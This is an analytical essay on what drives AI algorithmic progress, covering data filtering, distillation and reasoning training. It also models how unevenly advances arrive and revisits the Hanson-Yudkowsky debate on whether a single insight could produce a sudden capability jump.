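*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets in 416 experiments by keeping the model and training procedure fixed and changing only the text. At one model size, models trained on four older public datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on CORE, the set of 22 tests that Karpathy later used for nanochat. The best filter was a simple classifier that kept the top 10% of documents, and its results depended heavily on the examples of good text it had learned from. The score was 35.7 when those examples were Wikipedia articles and 41.0 when they were a mixture of answers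 to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Human judgments of quality were a poor guide to which documents would help.

A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens of the filtered text, scored five points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 of the same size, which Meta trained with seven times as much compute. But the two models were about level on CORE, and Llama 2 was ahead on the full set of 53 tests, so the sevenfold saving in compute depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the study as showing a gain of about 10× for the best dataset, with most older web datasets within 3× of one another.

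*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) compares data with other improvements more directly. Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a much more elaborate filter. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12× and better recipes a gain of 3.7×. On a log scale, data therefore accounted for about 66% of the combined gain.

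Those two gains multiply to 44×, but Patel and Han report a gain of 1.57× per year from changing both together, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. As in the ablations of transformer components, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. GPT-2, the baseline, was already a transformer, so the experiment shows that better data did more than later refinements to the transformer, but it doesn't compare the effect of better data with that of the transformer itself.

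The result also depends on how well the data suits the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test general knowledge in ordinary English. Different text would have done better on programming tests.

### Why filtering may matter less in larger runs

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that with enough compute, training on unfiltered data works best. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, for as many passes through the text as improved the results.

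A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with the raw sample than with four of the five filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with the raw sample. These larger models also benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

A developer with little compute can train on only a small part of the available text, so it helps to pick the best part. A developer with enough compute to train on all of it gains less from discarding text, because the model then has to train repeatedly on what remains, and each repetition improves it less. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that the ranking of datasets changed little between models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters. They enlarged the pool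 of raw text along with the model, so text was no scarcer for the larger models than for the small ones.

Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text will overtake a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Training compute would grow that much in less than five years if it kept rising fivefold a year. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample was 10 billion tokens and they tested only dense models without post-training. Still, it implies that the 12× gain from data at 10^19 FLOP may be smaller in frontier models. The gain from strict filtering seems to shrink with compute, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew.

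### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only the token the writer chose, but a teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, so the student learns more from each example. Developers can also have the teacher write whole answers or lessons, which the student trains on as synthetic data. Microsoft's Phi models, one of Millidge's examples, relied heavily on synthetic data.

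According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, a language model called BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain in training efficiency of about 33×.

But the student can't be trained without the teacher. If training BERT took 100 units of compute and DistilBERT took 3, the first student required 103 units in total. If ten such students share the teacher's compute, each accounts for 13 units, and the gain falls from 33× to less than 8×. Analysts normally count only the student's own training, so a trend that includes distilled models will show rapid algorithmic progress even when part of the compute has merely moved to another model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, and the low cost of its final training run doesn't include the cost of training that teacher.

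Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, because the developer of the best model has no better model to learn from. It also doesn't fully explain the fast progress in recent estimates. In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### Paid expert data

Developers also buy data that the web doesn't contain. Surge AI, which supplies training examples written or checked by people, had more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments in which a model attempts a task and a program checks the result.

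This spending shows that developers value the data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves. If a skill hardly appears in web text, more pretraining on web text may never teach it, and the compute-equivalent gain from data that does would have no finite value. The earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues doesn't help much either. It usually attributed most progress to better use of data, but Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted the credit to better use of parameters.

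All this work on data looks incremental. Li and colleagues chose their filter after hundreds of experiments, and its success depended on choices such as which Reddit forum to use as a model of good writing. Expert data covers one skill at a time. Distillation is a more general idea, but it mostly helps models that are catching up.

### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training begins with a model that can already solve some problems. The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, writing out its steps, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method called GRPO then gives each attempt a score:

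score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training doesn't require anyone to write out example solutions. It adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, then does the same on many other problems.

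If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. For a model with a 0.1% success rate, the chance is only 0.8%. Developers could therefore have known the whole method years earlier and gained little from it if their models rarely solved the problems.

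Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how good a model has to be before reinforcement learning can improve it. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to each copy. A copy saved after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining improved from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Some runs on these early copies brought no improvement. Copies that succeeded more often before reinforcement learning generally did better after it.

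This complicates a claim in Epoch AI's review that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Bansal and colleagues used a model smaller than the largest GPT-2, but a fifth of their model's pretraining text was high-quality mathematics, while GPT-2 had learned from pages that Reddit users linked to. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did. Years of incremental work on data therefore helped make the large step possible.

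Researchers also disagree about whether using reinforcement learning to train models to reason teaches them anything new. Several studies found that it makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but doesn't help it solve more problems when it gets many attempts, which suggests that it mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Bansal and colleagues reproduced this result when they first trained the model on written solutions, as is usual. When they applied reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, the model also solved more problems within 32 attempts, so the limit may come from the order of training.

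### How large was the gain?

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to find the compute needed to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on.

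On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this gave a gain of about 9×. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and a second pair of models from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Part of the gain comes from using more computation for each answer. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. They concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would be roughly 3× each in a total gain of 10×. But extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which users pay for with every answer. Even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so longer answers probably also account for some of the gain that Ho and Berg credit to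 training.

The gain also varies between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Mathematics and programming benefited most, perhaps because a program can check the answers. Developers also tend to test their models on these kinds of tasks, which could make the average gain look larger than it is.

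Better estimates have been slow to arrive. Epoch AI's review in February 2026 still used the figure of 10× for early reasoning models. The only yearly rate it listed for post-training as a whole was Anthropic's informal 3×, which Anthropic gave without explanation. Later models have probably gained more than the early reasoning models did. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models entirely to post-training, on the grounds that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from GPT-4o. But Ho and Berg thought that o3 might have started from the newer GPT-4.1, in which case some of the improvement came from better pretraining.

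Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of the best models' capabilities rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 points per year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but it began some months before o1 was released, and other improvements continued throughout.

### Does the gain from reasoning training grow with scale?

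A larger scale could mean a larger starting model or more reinforcement learning, and the evidence on the two differs.

Forethought thinks the gain probably grows strongly with the size of the starting model, because the method needs some initial successes and small models seem to stop improving sooner. It acknowledges that nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, however, the model with 4 billion parameters improved no more than the one with 1 billion. But that is a narrow range of sizes, and they measured improvement in test scores, which don't convert directly into compute. The evidence fits a threshold better than a steady rise, with reasoning training doing almost nothing until a model can solve some of the problems and then helping a great deal.

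More reinforcement learning keeps improving models, but the gains require large increases in compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare reinforcement learning with letting a model think for longer. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold improved performance about as much as increasing the compute for each answer 100-fold. Such increases in reinforcement learning were practical at first because developers had started with so little of it, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon.

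Better methods may reduce the compute that reasoning training needs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit et al., 2026) presents a training recipe whose results could be predicted from smaller runs, and tests it in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI cites the paper as evidence that changes to the recipe can alter how steeply performance rises with compute. Reasoning training has thus developed as the transformer did, through one large step and then a long series of refinements.

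### Adding data and reasoning to the total

The table combines the 3,360× reconstruction with gains of 12× from data and 10× from reasoning training. If all three multiply, the total is about 400,000×.

| Source | Gain | Log share | How it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352× | 45% | One large step, built from several earlier ones |
| Better data | 12× | 19% | Many small efforts |
| Reasoning training | 10× | 18% | One large step, with refinements still arriving |
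| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 10% | One correction |
| Other changes up to 2023 | 2.6× | 7% | Several small changes |

On these figures, the two deep insights, the transformer and reasoning training, account for about 63% of the total. In the original reconstruction, the transformer alone accounted for 72%. Millidge's claim that most progress comes from data fits the period since 2019 much better than the period since 2012.

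The calculation is very rough because it mixes loss with test scores, combines figures from slightly different periods, and uses a gain from data measured on small models. If better data gives only a 3× gain at the frontier, its share falls to about 10% and the share of the two deep insights rises to 71%. Including expert data and distillation could have the opposite effect, but the table omits them because no comparable figures exist.

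It may also be impossible to separate the contributions of data and reasoning training completely. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that the practice problems developers now buy would be useless if nobody had invented a way to train on them. Reasoning training would also achieve little without such problems, so dividing the credit is partly arbitrary, as it was with attention and the other components of the transformer.

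## Do advances arrive steadily or in bursts?

Whether future progress will be as concentrated as past progress depends on how much advances vary in size and how unevenly they arrive. Either can happen without the other. A field might make one advance a month for ten years but get most of its gain from a single one, or it might make a hundred equal advances in three short bursts.

### How large is the largest of 100 advances?

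Suppose a field makes 100 advances, and we measure the size of each by the logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain. A rough measure of lumpiness is the expected size of the largest advance divided by the expected total size of all 100.

In an exponential distribution, very large values are rare. If the average size is 1, the chance that an advance is larger than x is e^(−x), and the expected total is 100. To find the expected size of the largest, imagine 100 light bulbs whose lifetimes follow the same distribution. The first failure comes after 1/100 of a unit of time on average, because any of the 100 bulbs could be the one to fail. In this distribution, a bulb that has already burned for a while has the same expected life ahead of it as a new one. The next failure therefore takes another 1/99 on average, then 1/98, and so on. The last bulb lasts, on average,

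1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 5.19

so the largest advance has about 5% of the total.

In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, large values are much more common. With a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum size of 1, the chance that an advance is larger than x is x^(−1.5). An advance ten times the average size turns up about once in 160 tries, compared with once in 22,000 for the exponential. The average size is 1.5 / (1.5 − 1) = 3, so 100 advances have an expected total of 300. The expected size of the largest is about

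Γ(1/3) × 100^(2/3) ≈ 2.68 × 21.5 ≈ 58

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The largest advance therefore has about 19% of the total.

A few extreme histories pull up the 19% average. The largest advance makes up less than about 10% of the total in half of all histories with this Pareto distribution, and more than a third in one in twenty. So 100 recorded advances can easily look fairly similar in size even though the underlying process sometimes produces huge ones.

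It also matters whether "size" means the multiplier or its logarithm. If log gains follow an exponential distribution, the multipliers follow a power law, since the chance that ln f exceeds ln y is a power of y. Hanson's guess that the sizes of insights follow something like a power law therefore fits either the 5% case or the 19% case, depending on which he meant.

A log share as large as the transformer's 72% is unlikely under either distribution. It would practically never happen with 100 exponential advances, and would happen in about one history in 200 with the Pareto advances. But if the transformer counts as four equal advances, each has a share of 18%, close to what the Pareto distribution predicts for the largest advance.

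In the nanoGPT speedrun, which is a longer series, the largest of the first 77 records accounted for 11% of the total improvement. A share that large is typical for the Pareto distribution but would occur only about once in 100 times with the exponential. That record bundled several changes, so the advances themselves were more even than the records. Bundling is a less likely explanation for the later jump from adding a table of common phrases, which accounted for 30% of the total. In a series of 100 advances, a share of that size would be almost impossible with the exponential distribution and would occur about once in 13 times with the Pareto.

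### Hanson's citation test

Hanson has argued that AI progress is probably no lumpier than progress in other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he explained how lumpiness affects the amount of warning people would get. If human-level AI came from a single advance, with an expected wait of two centuries, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year, including the next. If it needed a great many small advances, the total time would vary by perhaps 10%, and people could see roughly how far they had come.

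Hanson's most concrete evidence was citations, which he said are about equally uneven in every field, even mathematics, with the most cited papers receiving a fairly small fraction of the total. If some fields depended on a few huge ideas, we would expect a few papers in those fields to collect an unusually large share. Hanson added that research on innovation finds mostly "lots of little things", and that big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which makes progress steadier still. On this view, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large advance, but in line with earlier ones in seventy years of computing.

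The claim about citations goes back to *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The results for every field studied fell on roughly the same lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve, with a variance of 1.3. On such a curve, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of the citations and the top 10% receive about 44%. If log gains were as uneven as citations, the largest of 100 advances would account for about 10% of the total.

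A larger study, *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), found more variation between fields. It covered about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields. If citations followed the same curve in every field, about 10% of each field's papers should have been among the top 10% overall, after adjusting citations for the field's average. The proportion was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood. Much of the deviation came from uncited papers, and leaving them out reduced the 55 fields to 23.

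Radicchi and Castellano responded in 2012 with a new adjustment. According to the review *Science of science* (2022), it also raises each field's citation counts to a power estimated from the data, which makes the curves match in nearly all fields. But raising counts to a power changes how spread out they are, so if fields need different powers, the fields are not equally lumpy. The differences are still modest, and Hanson's premise is therefore roughly right for most of science.

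*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that the top 20% of AI papers received about 80% of the citations, and that citations were spread more evenly among other papers in every discipline it examined. A lognormal distribution would give the top 20% that share if the natural log of citations had a variance of about 2.8. However, the study's AI papers are ones that use AI across the sciences, so few of them are about better algorithms.

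| Distribution of log gains | Expected share of the largest of 100 | Its gain if the total is 3,360× |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 1.5× |
| Lognormal, as uneven as citations in most fields | 10% | 2.3× |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 19% | 4.8× |
| Lognormal, as uneven as citations to AI papers | 23% | 6.3× |

Evidence from computer science points the same way. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers receive equal citations and close to 1 when a single paper receives nearly all of them. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, then rose to a peak of 0.69. The lognormal curve from 2008 has a Gini coefficient of about 0.58, so citations in computer science look more concentrated than they used to, when their distribution looked ordinary.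 The comparison is loose, because Lu and colleagues counted each year's citations to papers of all ages.

### What citations leave out

Citation counts are only weakly related to how much compute a paper's idea saves. The residual learning paper has more citations than the transformer paper, but nobody has measured a gain from it as large as the transformer's. Authors' connections also bias citation counts slightly. *Beyond Content* (2025) analysed 17,942 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that adding the authors' positions in the network of collaborators to a model that predicts citations lowered its error by 2.4% to 4.8%.

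More fundamentally, citations may reflect an idea's rank instead of how large an advance it is. Suppose researchers cite the best idea of the year equally often whether it is slightly better than the next one or vastly better. Citation patterns would then look the same in a field where a few advances are much larger than the rest as in a field where all advances are similar in size. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but considered it unlikely.

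Past data can also miss a rare and enormous advance. If one advance in 500 were like this, a series of 100 advances would contain none about 82% of the time. In the interview, Hanson described this objection as the idea that researchers "haven't come to the mother lode yet". Hanson replied that the objection assumes intelligence is fundamentally simple, with perhaps ten big pieces to find instead of 100,000 small ones. Hanson said academics like to look for simple essences, but the success of animals, companies and nations seems to come from many small advantages. This is an argument by analogy, and the citation data can't test it.

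According to AI Impacts' summary of the interview, Hanson could change his mind if he saw, among other things, examples of big innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance. Measurements published since then make the transformer a plausible example, although its advantage took years of growth in compute to reach its full size.

### Records arrive in clusters

Yin and Wang studied the timing of advances instead of their size. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. Their AI data, from the website Papers with Code, cover 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks. They called an attempt a record if it beat every earlier attempt at the same task.

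If each attempt were an independent random draw, the nth attempt would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, because each of the first n attempts would be equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in 100 attempts would then be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, the same sum as for the light bulbs. In 1,000 attempts it would be about 7.5. Yin and Wang found that records accumulated faster than this in all nine domains, but more slowly than if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

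The waits between records were very uneven. The probability of a wait of w attempts fell roughly as w^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3, so most attempts belonged to a few long stretches without a record. Records also came in clusters. The longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next one usually took. As a result, early luck had lasting effects, and some tasks progressed far faster than others in the same domain.

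Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components, each with a random score. With a fixed probability, an innovator draws new scores for every component (a radical reset). Otherwise, the innovator takes the best solution so far and redraws one component's score until it improves (an incremental refinement). After each success, the search moves on to the next component. That component is easy to improve because nobody has worked on it yet, so another record soon follows. A component that has already resisted many attempts has a high score that is hard to beat.

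In the model, the chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is approximately

1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q)

where n is the number of attempts so far and Q is the number since the last record. After 1,000 attempts, if the last record came 10 attempts ago, there is about a 50% chance of waiting at least 10 more. If it came 100 attempts ago, the chance is 90%.

In the model, a series of small refinements can produce long waits and sudden clusters without any radical idea, so the model doesn't support reading the bursts as evidence for deep insights. Its main predictions are the same for any mixture of the two kinds of innovation, as long as some or all attempts are incremental. Most records in the model are refinements, because a radical reset must beat everything that came before in a single draw.

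The model also predicts that progress depends on who can see the best solution. In one series of programming contests, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in phases when they could see each other's solutions as in phases when they could not. In closed data-science contests, only the record holder can see the best solution and keep refining it. The holder's chance of setting another record stayed nearly constant, while the chance for rivals, who had to beat a solution they had never seen, fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made.

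The study's biggest limitation for judging lumpiness is that it counts records without measuring how large each improvement was. In the speedrun, the table of common phrases would count as one record, and so would a change that saved half a second. Yin and Wang's results could therefore hold whether the largest advance supplied 5% of the total gain or 70%. They also measure waits in attempts rather than time, so a task with a long wait could still improve quickly if many teams were working on it. The AI data average only 27 algorithms per task, and data-science contests supply about 88% of all the attempts in the study. The finding that AI resembles the other domains is credible, but little of the evidence for the exact shape of the curves comes from AI.

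### What happens to research after a breakthrough?

If one breakthrough draws researchers away from other ideas, it could delay the next. Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attention was spread across all keywords. It stayed flat for decades, even after AlexNet in 2012, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. Researchers also moved between AI, systems and theory, and 54% of these roughly 919,000 moves were into AI.

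Lu and colleagues tracked individual ideas by treating every noun as one. A noun counted as established if at least ten papers used it in one year and at least ten in the next, as new in the first year it met this test, and as dead after failing it for three years in a row. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and declined after each jump. In each period, the number of living ideas grew along an S-shaped curve and then fell below it. The shortfall was slight after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough makes room for more ideas but uses them up faster than the last one did. They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology after two advances in determining protein shapes.

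Word counts are good evidence of what researchers write about, but weaker evidence of new ideas. A rise in new nouns followed by a decline would be expected if a breakthrough opened up a new area and other researchers then developed it, much like Yin and Wang's resets and refinements. But "attention" and "transformer" were common words long before 2017, so the most important idea of that year may have added no new noun, whereas a product name that appears in ten papers counts as a new noun. Lu and colleagues got similar results using phrases instead of single nouns, but phrases help only with ideas that have a distinctive name.

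The S-shaped curves are weaker evidence than the keyword counts. Lu and colleagues chose 2012 and 2017 as the dividing lines in advance, then fitted a formula with six adjustable numbers to each period. The period between AlexNet and the transformer has only about six yearly values, so the formula could fit almost any path through them. Lu and colleagues also say that the data since 2022 are too limited to draw a definite conclusion about language models.

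A decline in new words also doesn't show that algorithms are improving more slowly. Measured efficiency kept rising quickly after 2017, while researchers' attention was narrowing. A field can make rapid progress by refining one design for years, as it has with the transformer, and still have fewer alternatives when that design stops improving. Lu and colleagues' data fit this possibility, but testing it would require knowing which neglected ideas would have worked.

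### Three kinds of search

In his draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Tom Cunningham compares research to exploring a hidden landscape. Each point is a possible design, its height is how well the design works, and a researcher learns the height only by trying the design. The pattern of progress depends on how much one point's height reveals about the heights of others.

In a random landscape, one point reveals nothing about the rest, and research is a series of independent draws. Progress then depends on how common very good designs are:

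| Quality of designs | Expected best of n attempts | Effect of doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | n / (n + 1) | Roughly halves the remaining gap |
| Exponential, average 1 | About ln n + 0.58 | Adds about 0.69 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | About 2.68 × n^(2/3) | Multiplies it by about 1.6 |

In all three cases, records become rarer as attempts accumulate. On average, each record beats the last by the same amount if quality is exponentially distributed, and by the same percentage if it follows a Pareto distribution. Progress can still look smooth if effort grows. When the number of attempts doubles every year, the best quality found in the exponential case rises by the same amount each year. If quality is the logarithm of efficiency, efficiency then grows by a steady percentage, like the historical trend in algorithms, even though the researchers are searching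 blindly.

Blind search doesn't fit the other evidence, however. It predicts no clustering and only as many records as chance would produce, but Yin and Wang found clear clusters and more records than that. Cunningham points out that blind search also implies a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer.

On a rugged landscape, nearby points have similar heights, but the heights of distant points are unpredictable, as in a random walk. A researcher who finds a good design can improve it with small changes until none of them helps. Further progress then requires a jump to a distant design, which is usually worse at first. This landscape predicts runs of refinements, long plateaus and occasional large moves, and it fits Yin and Wang's clusters much better. It also helps explain why the best components of one recipe can fail in another.

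A regular landscape has a hidden pattern, so results in one place help predict results far away. Progress may be slow while researchers gather data, then fast once somebody recognises the pattern. Cunningham's example is Newtonian mechanics, which lets engineers predict the stability of any bridge without building it. A scaling law allows similar predictions in a narrower domain. Once Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted theirs, developers could choose a better balance of model size and data for training runs much larger than those in the experiments.

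AI research probably includes all three kinds of landscape. Cunningham quotes a 2021 study by Sherry and Thompson, which found almost no progress in nearly half of the algorithm families they examined, while 14% improved orders of magnitude more than hardware did. The landscape can also vary by problem, even for a single method. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2025) compared AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs through many rounds of selection, with a simple random search that used a language model to propose programs. The random search matched AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems. The researchers suggest that some of the improvement came from how people had formulated the problems, in which case the important insight came before the search began.

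### Bursts in each task, steady progress overall

Averaging over many tasks can hide the bursts in each one, as it did in Hernandez and Brown's example of optimisation software. If 100 tasks each improve in a single jump, at random times over ten years, their average rises by about 1% of the total every five weeks. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect overall progress in AI research to look smooth too as AI systems take over more of the work. In their model, each new generation of systems quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then stalls. The stalls are hard to see in overall progress, partly because new generations appear so often and partly because each human discovery gives the systems more to find.

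Averaging progress across tasks smooths out jumps only if they happen at different times. An advance that improves nearly every task at once, as the transformer eventually did in language, vision and speech, makes the average jump too. Yin and Wang analysed each task separately, so their results don't show how often records on different tasks come from the same idea.

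## Could one large insight cause a sudden jump in capability?

The argument that one large insight could cause a sudden jump, and put its discoverers far ahead, has four premises:

1. A large insight into how to build AI remains to be found.
2. It works at once, on hardware that already exists.
3. One group has it before anyone else, for long enough to use it.
4. The gain in efficiency turns into an equally large gain in what AI can do.

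Evidence that a few large insights account for much of innovation supports only indirectly the claim that another remains to be found, because a field can run out of them. It doesn't show that the next one would cause a sudden jump in capability. The transformer, for example, probably contributed more to training efficiency than any other advance since 2012, but its advantage over the LSTM took years of growing compute to reach its full size. Its inventors also published it immediately, and at first it mainly improved translation.

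If each of the four premises had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 1 in 16. Being certain that a large insight exists would raise this only to 1 in 8.

If every developer learned of a large insight on the same day, the whole field's capability could jump without any developer pulling ahead. In the 2011 debate, Hanson imagined computer copies of human brains that ran 20 times faster than the originals. If no team could run them more cheaply than its rivals, the economy would grow faster, but no team would gain an advantage.

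### What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that began in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to use its tools to improve one another, keep the results secret, and emerge able to dominate most industries. Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw what computer tools would look like years before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need many small improvements.

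Hanson then listed 15 factors that make the best competitor pull further ahead of the rest. One is "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices. Others include how much past success helps a competitor win again, how easily information leaks, and how many standards the competitors share. Yudkowsky accepted the list and suggested additions. He focused mostly on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement.

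Yudkowsky's essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes three sources of sudden change. In a cascade, one advance leads to another, as farming led to trade, debt records and writing. A cycle feeds its output back into its input, as in the first nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom caused an average of k others to split. The physicists reached k = 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away. An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did.

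Cascades and cycles can turn small steps into a jump, so a jump may not need a large insight. But the reactor is a weak analogy for AI, because Enrico Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium would start the reaction, while one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model to quantify his prediction.

In 2011, Hanson summarised six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights remain undiscovered. One was that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which might point to a common mechanism. Another was that human reasoning has many specific failings that a better design might avoid. Hanson replied that mental abilities could be correlated because people who are clever in different ways have children together, and that the failings may be a trade-off for thinking quickly and with few resources. These replies weaken the case for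 a missing insight but don't rule one out.

They also discussed whether one team could have such an insight alone. Hanson said that if two teams each have thirty insights that the other lacks, neither is far ahead. He agreed that a single decisive insight is more likely to be held by only one team at some point. Being first is therefore a bigger advantage if progress depends on a few large insights, but how long the lead lasts depends on whether the insight leaks and how quickly rivals catch up.

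Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described two extreme scenarios. In the local one, a single AI pulls ahead of the world because of a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has. This scenario has five other conditions:

- There are few leading projects.
- They publish little of their research.
- Their designs differ too much for one project to borrow from another.
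- The leading AI can use much more hardware without breaking up into separate systems.
- Its abilities rise so steeply near the end that a lead of seven days becomes decisive.

In the global scenario, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements, and most inventors gain more by selling an innovation than by hiding it. Yudkowsky noted that the conditions in each scenario don't have to occur together.

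Yudkowsky favoured the local scenario mainly because he expected AI to gain a great deal from improving itself. In an example he called too extreme to be plausible, somebody finds a simple trick that produces superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) five seconds later. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time. But this depends on how quickly AI can act on the trick, since a large insight that takes two years to apply would give rivals plenty of time. He also moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, which helped persuade him that the global scenario was at least thinkable.

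### How many years of progress is one insight worth?

The size of an insight can be converted into years of ordinary progress:

years of progress = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

If algorithms improve 3× a year and training compute grows 4×, effective compute grows 12× a year. If algorithms improve 10× a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, effective compute grows 40×.

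| Gain from the insight | Years of progress at 12× a year | Years of progress at 40× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100× | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 352× (the transformer at 2023 compute) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000× | 2.8 | 1.9 |

An insight that produced a tenfold improvement would be one of the largest on record, but it would bring future models forward by less than a year. The same insight would save less time if the field were already improving faster.

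Using the insight also takes time. Suppose a developer needs three months to train a new model with it. At 12× a year, effective compute would have grown about 1.9× in that time anyway, and an insight worth a tenfold gain would raise that to about 19×. Rivals would notice, but they could make up the tenfold difference within a year through ordinary progress.

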